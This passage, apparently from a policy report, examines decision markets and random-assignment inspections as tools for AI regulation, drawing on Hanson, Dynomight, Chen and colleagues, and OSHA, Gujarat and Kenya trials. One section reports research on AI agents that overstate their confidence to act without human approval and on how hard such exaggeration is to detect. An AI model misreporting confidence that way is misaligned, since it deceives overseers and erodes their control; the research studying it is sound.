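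Decision markets produce such forecasts through betting. Robin Hanson, the economist who suggested the random overrides described earlier, recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first posted the idea in April 1996. He calls it "futarchy" when a government uses it. The developer opens one market for releasing the model and another for holding it back. Contracts in the release market pay $1 if a serious incident follows within a year, so a price of 15 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 15%. The other market works the same way. Once the developer has decided, everyone who bet in the rejected option's market gets a refund, because nobody will see what would have happened.

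These refunds can distort the prices and give forecasters a reason to lie. Random decisions would fix both problems, but Hanson and others think there are easier ways to deal with them.

### How refunds distort the prices

Suppose traders think there is a 70% chance that a model is fairly safe and a 30% chance that it is dangerous. Holding the model back also carries some risk, because someone could steal it or it could misbehave inside the company. The table gives invented probabilities of a serious incident.

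| Model | If released | If held back |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe (70% likely) | 4% | 2% |
| Dangerous (30% likely) | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Releasing the model raises the risk by 10.4 percentage points on average. But traders know that staff will test the model privately and release it only if it turns out to be safe. A bet in the release market will therefore count only if the model is safe, so the contract is worth 4 cents. A bet in the other market will count only if the model is dangerous, so that contract is worth 10 cents. Anyone who treats the difference between the prices as the effect of release will conclude that releasing the model lowers the risk by 6 points.

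Hanson calls this decision selection bias. It is the same confounding that distorts the record of past audits, but here it comes from traders' guesses about what the staff will know. His example on Overcoming Bias is a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only that the two possible share prices, with and without the executive, correspond to a point inside an oval on a graph, and that every point is equally likely. The board knows the exact point and decides accordingly. Speculators therefore price the "dismissed" contract by averaging over the part of the oval where the board dismisses the executive, and the "kept" contract by averaging over the rest. In Hanson's drawing, the share price averaged over the whole oval is higher without the executive, but the "kept" contract has the higher market price. He designed the drawing as a worst case, and he thinks the other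 ovals he drew show that such reversals are rare.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional prediction market prices are no better than correlations. One market put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The difference could be because a no-fly zone would have led to war, or because declaring one would have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks too.

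Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the prices make the decision, so that no official's private knowledge can affect it, doesn't work either. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and someone offers you a contract that pays $1 for heads. Before the flip, a laser scan will reveal the coin's true chance of heads, b, and you will get your money back unless b is above 50%. You should now be willing to pay at least 50 cents, because the bet only goes ahead if the coin favours heads. (If you pay 50 cents, you get back E[max(b, 0.5)] dollars on average, which is never less than 50 cents.) A market of informed traders works like a less accurate scan. If your bet goes ahead only when the price ends above 50 cents, other people's bids will tend to cancel it when the chance of heads is low, so you should bid more than 40 cents.

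Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can solve this as long as a low final price cancels the bets. Two traders might agree about everything that could happen if the bets go ahead, and disagree only about what the coin would do if the price ended too low. Any bid would then have the same expected return for both, so they would bid the same amount even though they disagree about the coin.

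### Two coins on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, ran one of Dynomight's thought experiments as a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Under the rules, traders learn which side it is 24 hours before the markets close. Bailey then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

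Before the announcement, coin A was slightly more likely to land heads. But traders quickly pushed the price of coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. They would win if coin B always landed heads, and if it always landed tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. A contract that pays either $1 or a refund is worth buying at any price under $1. Another user created extra markets on the two prices to try to close the gap, but it stayed large.

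Dynomight concluded that decision markets don't work in general, and that their defenders must say which extra assumptions make them work. The newsletter's author replied that the example was contrived. It requires exact odds that everyone knows, an announcement scheduled before the decision, and a choice that depends only on the prices.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the early prices were badly biased, but blames the announcement, which came after traders had set those prices and before the decision. Once everyone knew what coin B was, the prices were accurate and pointed to the right coin. So Bailey's market shows that prices can be far off a day before a decision, but not that following the final prices leads to bad choices.

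Dynomight has a variant that can lead to a bad choice. Every day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets immediately, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The closing and the announcement are equally likely to come first. If p is the chance that coin B always lands heads and U is the price of its contract, a buyer breaks even when

½(p − U) + ½p(1 − U) = 0

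The first term is the average gain if the markets close first and the organiser flips coin B. The second is the gain if the announcement comes first, since the buyer then either wins or gets a refund. Solving for U gives 2p/(1 + p), or 74 cents when p is 59%. Choosing coin B over coin A then lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if p were 45%, coin B would still sell for 62 cents, more than coin A's 60 cents. If the markets closed before the announcement, the organiser would flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance. Hanson agrees that basing decisions on a naive reading of prices like these would be a mistake.

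### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters may have a reason to lie even when no new information arrives before the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. The manager pays forecasters according to how much they improve the forecast for the developer hired.

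If the expert is honest, she raises A's forecast to 70% and the manager hires B. She earns nothing, because nobody will see how A would have done. But if she falsely lowers B's forecast to below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect to be paid for her ten-point correction. The lie costs her nothing, since B never does the job, but it leaves the manager with a 70% chance of success instead of 80%.

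A forecaster of AI incidents could be in the same position. She might work out that releasing a model is less risky than the market suggests. She would then profit only if the developer released it, so she would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of holding it back.

In ordinary forecasting, a strictly proper score prevents this kind of lying, because a forecaster's expected score is highest only when she reports exactly what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises her by the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if every option always has some chance of being taken.

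Their score takes an ordinary strictly proper score s and divides it by dₐ, the probability that the organiser would take option a:

score = s(forecast for a, outcome) / dₐ

The proof that it works takes two lines:

expected score = Σₐ dₐ × E[s(forecast for a, outcome of a)] / dₐ

= Σₐ E[s(forecast for a, outcome of a)]

The probabilities cancel, leaving the total the forecaster would expect if someone tried every option and scored every forecast. Honesty maximises each part of that total, and she can't raise it by influencing the decision. The payments use the same inverse-probability weights as the risk-score lottery, which applied them to incidents. These weights also remove decision selection bias, provided the organiser draws the final choice by lot with the stated odds.

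To see why every option needs a chance, suppose one has none, and two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report has the same expected payment for both of them, because they disagree only about something that can't happen. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and it can't be the honest report for both. (The theorem assumes forecasters who care only about average winnings and consider each forecast separately. Someone who plans to bet again later might still mislead the other traders first, as in any prediction market.)

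### What a 1% chance costs

Dividing by a probability of 1% multiplies every payment by 100. Suppose a manager pays $1,000 per point of Brier score. An expert who raises a forecast from 60% to 70% gains $70 if the project finishes on time and loses $130 if it doesn't. If the manager had only a 1% chance of choosing that developer, the expert would gain $7,000 or lose $13,000 if the developer was chosen, and nothing otherwise. If she is right about the 70%, her average gain is $10 whether the developer is certain to be chosen or has a 1% chance.

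The organiser's largest possible loss therefore grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues show that the organiser can stay within a budget by giving each option a minimum probability, equal to the most the organiser could owe on that option in an ordinary market divided by the budget. An AI developer that could owe $5,000 on an option in an ordinary market, and is willing to lose at most $1 million, has to give that option at least a 0.5% chance. The favoured option can have the remaining probability.

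Forecasters can also owe large sums under this score. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, solve that problem with contracts that traders pay for upfront. If the organiser has a 1% chance of taking an option, a winning contract on that option pays $100 instead of $1, and traders get no refund if the organiser doesn't take it. Someone who buys a contract for 70 cents loses that money at least 99% of the time but can't lose more.

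Very small odds of a random decision suit a market much better than a trial. In the earlier example, the risk of a disaster added $100 million to the expected loss from each random waiver. That averages $5 million per decision if the regulator randomly waives 5% of restrictions, and $100,000 if it waives 0.1%. At 0.1%, the regulator would learn almost nothing from a trial. A market could still produce a forecast for every decision, because the prospect of a large payment motivates the forecasters. But with so few random cases, it would take years to find out whether the forecasts were accurate.

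The organiser also has to keep its promise to follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who vows to hire the slower developer occasionally isn't credible. If the draw required an AI developer to release a dangerous model, the developer would probably find a reason not to, and traders who expected this would bet as if release were impossible. If the model could plausibly cause a catastrophe, the developer shouldn't make the promise. Without it, the developer can't run a market in which honest forecasts about release are strictly the best choice for traders.

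### Choosing the moment instead of rolling dice

Hanson thinks organisers can usually avoid decision selection bias without random decisions. The bias arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and somebody then uses it to decide. Organisers can prevent this by ensuring that no new information appears between the pricing and the decision.

According to Overcoming Bias, this involves either letting the market price determine the decision directly or having the people who decide trade too, so that prices reflect what they know. The organiser also announces when the decision will be made, measures prices over a short period, and pays extra for information just before that period begins. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests opening a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

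This works well in the release example. If staff trade on their test results before the decision, the price for release will move to 4 cents and the price for holding back to 2 cents if the model is safe, or to 40 and 10 cents if it is dangerous. Both pairs of prices correctly show that releasing the model adds risk.

Some opponents of decision markets reply that a market can create the bias by itself. Suppose traders believe that an expensive and useless monument will be approved only when the economy is doing well. Contracts that pay out if the monument goes ahead will then be worth more, and their high price will get the monument approved. This argument has some force only if traders know things about the economy that the prices don't show at the moment of decision. Otherwise, they learn nothing new from a decision based on those prices. A few prices can't reflect everything that thousands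 of people know, so the size of the remaining bias needs to be measured.

Hanson's conditions don't stop forecasters from lying about options when their forecasts won be scored. A commenter on Dynomight's essay argued that the market's choice of the best option is more reliable than its prices. A trader whose own bid would put an option in first place can't count on a refund, so she shouldn't pay more than she thinks it is worth.

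That is a good reason to expect traders not to push a bad option into first place, but it doesn't help remove one that is already there. Suppose option B costs 61 cents and is worth 55, while option A costs 60 cents and is worth 60. Traders can profit by betting against B, but only while B stays ahead. The bet that pushes B below A cancels all the others, so traders have a reason to stop just short of it. Dynomight found the same problem in markets that take effect only above a fixed price. People who correctly bet that the price is too high tend to get refunds, while those who are wrong lose money.

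An AI developer would also find Hanson's conditions awkward to meet. Its staff would have to bet on confidential test results. It would have to stop testing before the market closed, or reopen the market after every surprising result, because nobody should release a model that a late test shows to be dangerous.

The blogger Scott Alexander has also proposed a solution. Hanson added a link to it in January 2026 without saying whether he agrees.

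There is little real evidence for leaving decisions to markets. After the coin experiment, Manifold's users played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, always choosing the move with the highest price, and won 4–3. Even *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* expresses doubt that this was a meaningful test, and a side that picked its moves at random would have had a 50% chance of winning.

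### Forecasting a test instead of the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast about an option that the organiser didn't take. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid this problem in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* by scoring forecasts of a proxy instead. For example, a developer choosing between two safeguards could privately run a small test of one of them. Forecasters would predict the test result for each safeguard without knowing which one had been tested. The developer would pay them according to how well they predicted the actual result, then choose the safeguard that looked better. Forecasters can't gain by influencing the choice, because their pay doesn't depend on it, and the developer never has to pick the worse option.

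A developer with no test result of its own has two other ways to get one. It can give one expert a share of the profits in return for honest information, and have everyone else predict what that expert knows. Or it can ask two experts and pay them when their answers agree, with a penalty for always giving the same answer.

Wang and Pfeiffer tried the first version in a simulation with three software agents and two options. Each private signal was right two-thirds of the time. After about 5 million rounds of learning, the choices were as good as those calculated from all the signals. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with human forecasters for later work.

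The method assumes that everyone's errors are independent and that nobody colludes. AI experts read the same papers and run similar tests, so they probably share many errors. The method also pays forecasters to predict the test's result rather than the harm. A forecaster who knows of a danger that the developer's test will miss earns the most by predicting a clean result. Proxy forecasting is therefore best suited to questions that already have a good small test, which are also the questions where a developer least needs forecasters.

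### Which bets should count

Random decisions help much more under some betting rules than others. Critics of decision markets sometimes object that deciding 5% of cases at random hardly reduces the bias, and they are right if bets also pay out on the other 95%, which staff decide deliberately. The table applies three rules to the release example.

| Which decisions settle the bets | Price if released | Price if held back | Apparent effect of release (points) |
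|---|---|---|---|
| All, with staff deciding every case | 4% | 10% | −6 |
| All, with a coin deciding 5% of cases | 4.4% | 9.5% | −5.2 |
| Only those the coin decides | 14.8% | 4.4% | +10.4 |

In the second row, the coin flips are too rare to affect the averages, so the market still makes release look safer. The third row gives the true effect because the staff's private tests don't influence which bets count.

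Dynomight describes the third rule with a 20-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, all traders get their money back and the organiser decides freely, using the market prices or not. If it shows 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. The organiser's choice after a roll of 1 to 19 can't change the payout of any bet, so another of the critics' objections doesn't hold here. They say that once officials act on prices, traders will take that into account and the prices will stop showing the effects of decisions.

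Under Hanson's plan to reject 5% of accepted changes at random, the bets would also have to depend on the decision being random, an issue raised by a reader of Overcoming Bias. Most rejections would still be deliberate ones based on the market's forecasts, so a bet that applied to every rejection would mix deliberate and random rejections.

A regulator could also use prediction markets to decide which trials to run. Dynomight suggests collecting proposals for 100 expensive randomised trials, letting people bet on the results of all of them, and then running five chosen at random. Bets on the other 95 are refunded, but their prices remain as forecasts of what those trials would have found and can help in choosing ten more to run. For audits or restrictions, this would give the regulator forecasts for many trials while requiring it to run only a few.

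### Manipulation and idle money

If bets count only after a rare random draw, an interested company might be able to move the price to where it wants by betting. Suppose a release is worth $10 million to a developer and officials follow the prices 80% of the time. They decide 1% of cases by coin flip, so bets on release count only 0.5% of the time. The developer gains about $7.9 million on average by making its model look safe. It could therefore risk almost $1.6 billion on misleading bets and still break even on average.

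The developer's expected loss on those bets is only $7.9 million (0.5% of $1.6 billion), and traders who bet against it can expect to win the same amount. The rare draw multiplies the money both sides need by 200 but doesn't change who profits on average. The objection therefore depends on whether honest traders can raise that much money.

Traders may not want to correct a mispriced conditional bet, because their money earns nothing while they wait. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* contrasts such a bet with a savings account that pays 4%. Suppose a trader spends $1,000 on contracts that cost 10 cents but are worth 15. If the bets count, she gains $500 on average, but they count only 0.5% of the time, so her expected gain is $2.50. The savings account would pay her $40 over a year.

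But she doesn't have to wait a year, because she gets her money back straight after the draw unless it makes her bets count. Interest on $1,000 is about 11 cents a day, so the trade is worthwhile if the draw comes within about three weeks. Idle money is a serious problem for markets that stay open for months, but not for one that closes shortly before a decision. The stakes still have to be large enough to reward her research, and $2.50 is too little for a day spent studying a model.

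Lottery collateral would further reduce the cost of waiting. A provider sells claims that pay $1 only if the draw selects the bets on release to count. At odds of 0.5%, each claim is worth half a cent, so the trader can back her $1,000 bet with $5 of claims. Her expected gain is still $2.50, which is now a 50% return, the same as in an ordinary market. Buyers have no private information about the draw, so the provider doesn't risk selling only to people who know they will win. An exchange could also run 100 markets at once and draw one to count, so the same money could back bets in all of them. (Wang and Pfeiffer's prepaid contracts have a similar effect.) Somebody still has to guarantee the rare large payment, and everyone has to trust the draw.

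The collateral also makes manipulation cheaper. Honest traders protect the price by recognising when it is false, but a developer usually knows more about its own model than they do. If the developer bets heavily that a release is safe, other traders may take the bet as good news and follow it. The newsletter's author thinks manipulation is a real problem and expects manipulators to lose money eventually, but says this could take a long time.

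A regulator could ban developers from betting on their own releases. The ban would undermine Hanson's approach, which needs the decision-makers to trade. It would do less damage to a market that settles only on random decisions, although traders would lose access to what the developer knows.

### AI agents that report their own confidence

Sometimes the forecaster is an AI agent, and its forecast decides what it may do. A coding agent might have to state how confident it is that a change will work, and be free to make the change without human approval only if its stated confidence is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent whose training rewards both accurate confidence and acting without approval. They assume a Brier score for accuracy and a fixed approval threshold t. If p is the true chance of success, the agent does better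 by overstating its confidence whenever

w_A × R > w_C × (t − p)²

R is the reward for the task, and w_A and w_C are the weights on autonomy and accuracy. With a threshold of 90% and a true chance of 70%, the right-hand side is 0.04 × w_C. If R is 1, the agent exaggerates whenever w_A is more than 4% of w_C.

Lovén and colleagues prove that if some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold, such an agent can do any two of three things, but not all three: always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately, and act without approval. They tested five related predictions in 540 settings in which a language model wrote several answers and software kept the highest-scoring one. The results supported all five, and the team replicated them with two more families of models. Small exaggerations are hard to catch, because halving the size of an exaggeration roughly quadruples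 the number of cases an overseer needs to detect it.

Chen's solution doesn't work for these agents. In a decision market, the organiser pays for the forecasts and can divide the payment by the probability of the decision made. Here every report is scored, but the agent also gains from approval itself. Suppose the overseer ignored the reported confidence in 5% of cases and decided those by coin toss. The left-hand side of the condition would shrink by only 5%, so most agents that exaggerated before would still do so. Lovén and colleagues instead propose that a separate critic, which gains nothing from approval, report the confidence.

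### An experiment that could settle the argument

Theory settles some of this disagreement. When forecasters are paid only for accuracy, honest forecasting can be strictly their best choice only if every option has some chance of being taken. Theory can't settle how large the bias is when an organiser follows Hanson's advice, or whether traders will put effort into bets that rarely count. According to Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes to run laboratory experiments on how to base decisions on such market prices.

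A useful experiment would need decisions whose true effects the researchers know, which real releases can't provide. They could build 400 pairs of options, each with a fixed chance of success, and give real-money traders different partial clues about them. They would then assign each pair by lot to one of four rules:

1. Officials with their own private clues decide after the market closes.
2. The prices decide at an announced moment, after those officials have traded.
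3. A coin decides 5% of cases, and only those bets count.
4. Every option has at least a 5% chance, and the organiser divides payments by the odds.

In half of the markets under each rule, the researchers would secretly pay one trader to get the worse option chosen. They would compare the price gap with the true difference between the options, and count how often the better option had the higher price. With 100 pairs per rule and errors that typically vary by 10 percentage points from pair to pair, they could measure each rule's average bias to within about 2 points. If Hanson is right, the second rule should show almost no bias. If Dynomight is right, the second rule's prices should stay wrong even at the announced moment, and the third and fourth rules should do better. If idle money and long odds discourage traders, prices under the third and fourth rules should be less accurate than under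 the second, even if the errors average out to zero.

AI developers could run a similar test on questions they can answer in a laboratory, such as how often an agent deletes a database with and without a safeguard. Traders would bet as if the developer were going to try only one version, and the developer would refund the bets on the other. It would then run both versions, so it could also check the prices for the one whose bets it had refunded.

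## What inspections assigned by lottery have shown in other industries

Several governments have used lotteries to decide which factories or clinics to inspect. Some wanted to learn what inspections achieve, and others had too few inspectors to visit every site. The results give a rough idea of how much an ordinary inspection helps, and of how much a regulator loses when sites are chosen at random rather than by its staff.

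### Random inspections in California

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Many of those inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones has the same problem as comparing audited AI systems with unaudited ones.

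From 1996 to 2006, however, California's state regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors hadn't visited. Inspections lowered injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. (The published limits are −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083, which fit the two percentages only if they are on a logarithmic scale.)

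In testimony to a congressional subcommittee the following month, Levine explained why the team hadn't used the injury logs that OSHA makes companies keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order the company to keep fuller records, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The team used injured workers' insurance claims instead, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to record claims differently. Incident reports from AI companies could mislead in the same way if audits lead the companies to report more fully.

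The title's claim of "no detectable job loss" is well supported. Employment rose by 2.7% relative to the comparison group, with an interval from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. The evidence on sales is much weaker because it is compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The regulator drew the inspected workplaces by lot, but the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw and lost, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one of similar size in the same industry and region. Levine told Congress that the result was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. A review by the US Department of Labor, again under the same title, classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The Department is right about the design. If the regulator left some kinds of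 firm out of the draw, the matched firms may differ from the inspected ones in unrecorded ways. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which is reassuring, but the researchers could have avoided this problem if the regulator had kept a list of the workplaces that lost the draw.

### The federal lottery

OSHA ran a much larger lottery because it didn't have enough inspectors. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) analyses its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA surveyed at least 60,000 workplaces and listed the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates, followed by a secondary list of about 7,000. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many sites at random from the office's part of the list. The sites didn't know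 they were on a list until an inspector arrived.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research, reports an earlier analysis of 13,251 workplaces that entered the draws between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, the workplaces that OSHA drew had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) than the ones it didn't draw. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the drawn sites, so the estimated reduction from an actual inspection is about 4%. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 14. The analysis found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

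That figure and California's 9.4% compare different things, although the first looks much worse. The California team picked comparison firms that inspectors hadn't visited, whereas inspectors later visited many of the firms that lost the federal lottery. An appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows how the difference between the groups shrank.

| Years after the draw | Drawn sites inspected so far | Other sites inspected so far |
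|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 6% |
| 2 | 76% | 17% |
| 3 | 78% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 28% |

By the fourth year, the draw had raised the inspection rate by only 50 percentage points. In the 2023 analysis, drawn sites had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries, so the earlier correction for departures from the draw gives 3.5/0.5, or 7% fewer per inspection. The published estimate is 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. The correction is debatable because most inspections of sites that weren't drawn happened in later years and had less time to prevent injuries.

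The late visits also make the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error, from 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, and a regulator would need four times as many sites to offset this. By this rough calculation, a lottery with more than 13,000 workplaces was only slightly more precise than the California study, which had 818 workplaces and a standard error of about 4 points.

In the 2023 analysis, the estimated effect of being drawn is just significant at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.04. Johnson and colleagues had posted a plan in July 2015 to follow sites for three years. They changed it to four in January 2016, after learning that fewer of the sites not drawn had been inspected than they had expected. They made the change publicly and for a good reason, but a p-value of 0.04 is barely stronger evidence than one of 0.07, so the later paper did not turn a failure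 into a success.

This study also relies on injuries that the sites reported to OSHA, so better record-keeping after a visit could hide part of the improvement. When Johnson and colleagues left out every site that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, the estimated reduction in injuries at the drawn sites grew from 3.5% to 4%. But this check removes different kinds of site from the two groups, because inspections lead to citations. OSHA had cited 7% of the drawn sites and 4% of the others.

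A smaller federal trial had far too few sites to reliably detect the effect of a typical inspection. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) covered 2,520 workplaces that OSHA randomly split into three groups in 2011. One group got a letter warning of their high injury rates, another got the letter and an inspection, and the rest got neither. No effect was statistically significant. Even with a second analysis of sites near OSHA's cutoffs, Peto and colleagues could rule out only very large effects, such as inspections cutting the injury rate by more than 40%. Earlier research had suggested that inspections cut it by about 3%.

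### How many injuries better targeting would have prevented

Johnson and colleagues also used OSHA's lottery to find out which sites gain most from an inspection. They split the lottery's sites in half at random and trained two models on one half. One predicted how many injuries a site would have without an inspection, and the other predicted how much an inspection would change that number. In the other half, they identified the sites that would have been chosen for inspection using each model's predictions. The real lottery had selected some of those sites and not others, so comparing the two groups gave the effect of inspecting that kind of site. They repeated this with 250 different splits.

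Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), an economics blog post, quotes the results. With the same number of inspections, OSHA would have prevented 2.2 times as many injuries as it did by inspecting the sites where the model predicted the largest effect, and 2.1 times as many by inspecting those where it predicted the most injuries. Inspecting the sites with the most injuries in past years, which requires no model, would have prevented 1.9 times as many. OSHA had instead chosen sites using a single year's injury rate from two years earlier. Conversable Economist points out that a site can have one terrible year through bad luck and then fix the problem, leaving little for a later inspector to correct.

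Choosing sites by their predicted injuries worked about as well as choosing them by the predicted effect of an inspection. In a separate check on the 2007–2010 lists, the sites with the highest predicted injuries gained slightly more than those with the highest predicted effects. This supports sending auditors to the most worrying AI systems, as long as the worry rests on good, recent evidence.

In a summary for The Regulatory Review, Johnson and colleagues put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. Part of this figure comes from extrapolating to sites that were on OSHA's lists but not in the usable part of the lottery. The researchers checked that their model predicted injuries about as well at those sites as at the others. They couldn't check its predictions of an inspection's effect, because nobody can observe that effect at a single site.

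The better rules choose from the same lists that OSHA used, so the 16,000 injuries are a rough estimate of how many more OSHA could have prevented by not choosing from those lists at random. But nobody knew in 2001 how much better the alternatives were, and the lottery provided the data needed to measure the difference. A regulator could assign inspections by lottery for a few years, switch to the rule that does best, and continue to assign a small share at random to check that the rule still works.

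### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Pollution officials in the Indian state of Gujarat were already better than chance at finding the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of 960 industrial plants, run with the state's pollution regulator between 2009 and 2011. Half of the plants, chosen by lot, got enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum, and the regulator had to spread the extra visits among them at random. Officials inspected the other half as they saw fit, visiting 44% of those plants less than once a year. The trial only added inspections, so officials didn't have to cancel any they wanted.

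Inspectors visited the treated plants more than twice as often and cited more than twice as many of them for breaking pollution limits. But an independent survey at the end found that compliance had risen by only four percentage points (p = 0.087) and that average pollution hadn't fallen significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants that were close to the limit. The regulator found no more extreme polluters (plants emitting at least five times the limit) in the treated group than in the control group.

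Most of the extra visits to the treated half of the plants were assigned at random, while officials chose most of the visits to the other half. To compare the two kinds of inspection, Duflo and colleagues estimated how much an average visit ended up costing a plant in new equipment and penalties. The cost was about $1,340 per visit in the treated half and $2,650 in the other half.

These amounts depend heavily on the researchers' model. Equipment has a known price, but nobody records the profit a plant loses when officials cut off its electricity, so the team inferred the loss from what plants did to avoid it. They sorted 9,624 documents into 7,423 sequences, each starting with an inspection and ending when the regulator accepted the plant as compliant. At each step in the model, a plant either pays for equipment now or risks a penalty later. If a plant pays $5,000 to avoid a one-in-four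 chance of closure, for example, it must expect closure to cost at least $20,000. The estimates are reliable only if managers reason this way and can guess what the regulator will do next.

The model also measures what a visit costs the plant, not how much pollution it prevents. Duflo and colleagues read this cost as a sign of what the regulator wanted to achieve and don't claim that it measures the benefit to society. For example, if officials closed a plant out of spite, the closure would make their judgement look more valuable.

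Another difficulty is that the random visits were made in addition to the ordinary ones. Officials had probably already visited the worst plants, so even a carefully chosen extra visit might have achieved less than their average one. The twofold gap may therefore partly reflect the lower value of extra visits, and not only the difference between choosing plants by judgement and choosing them at random.

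Well-chosen inspections were about twice as valuable as random ones in both Gujarat and the OSHA study. The similarity in size is probably a coincidence, because one team counted costs to plants and the other counted injuries. The more useful finding is that well-chosen inspections did better in both, which is a reason to use a risk-score lottery rather than a plain one wherever staff can recognise the most dangerous cases.

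### Auditors whom the plant can't choose

Gujarat also requires some highly polluting plants to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whom the plants had always chosen and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly this worked. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, and auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit. On paper, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

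The researchers ran a trial with all 473 plants in two regions that had to file these reports. According to 3ie, 233 of them were in the new system. Each of these had to accept an auditor chosen at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants carried on as before.

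Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and the same auditors reported higher readings under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't due to more honest auditors. About six months after the last audit, an independent survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for very high readings.

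The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but it comes from comparing the two years rather than from a separate lottery. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might see a smaller improvement.

This trial chose plants for the new system at random so that the researchers could measure its effect. It also assigned auditors at random, but this was part of the reform itself and stopped plants from shopping around for a lenient one. An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor has a similar conflict of interest. A regulator could assign auditors by lot without leaving any system unaudited, so the moral objections to random waivers don't apply. The practical problems are that few auditors may be able to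 test the most advanced systems, and that developers would have to trust their secrets to an auditor they didn't choose.

### Clinics that share patients

Inspecting one site can change what happens at another. If officials close an unlicensed clinic, its patients have to go elsewhere, which biases a comparison between clinics if some of those patients go to clinics in the control group. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023) dealt with this in Kenya by assigning whole local markets by lottery. They grouped all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 markets and assigned each market to one of two inspection programmes or to a control group.

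Over 13 months from November 2016, government inspectors scored the facilities in the first two groups against a patient-safety checklist. They could order a facility to close or give it a deadline to improve. Facilities in one of these groups also had to display a letter grade. The researchers' own team later scored the facilities again.

Inspections raised the average score by 0.49 standard deviations, with larger gains at private facilities (0.58) than at public ones (0.31). Displaying the grade made no difference. About 87% of the improvement came from facilities getting better and 5% from bad ones closing. Inspections cost far less than the mentoring programmes that other countries have tried. One in Tanzania cost more than $8,000 per facility, at least 26 times as much as the inspections, and raised safety scores by 4.4 percentage points. Inspections raised them by 8.8 points at similar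 facilities in Kenya.

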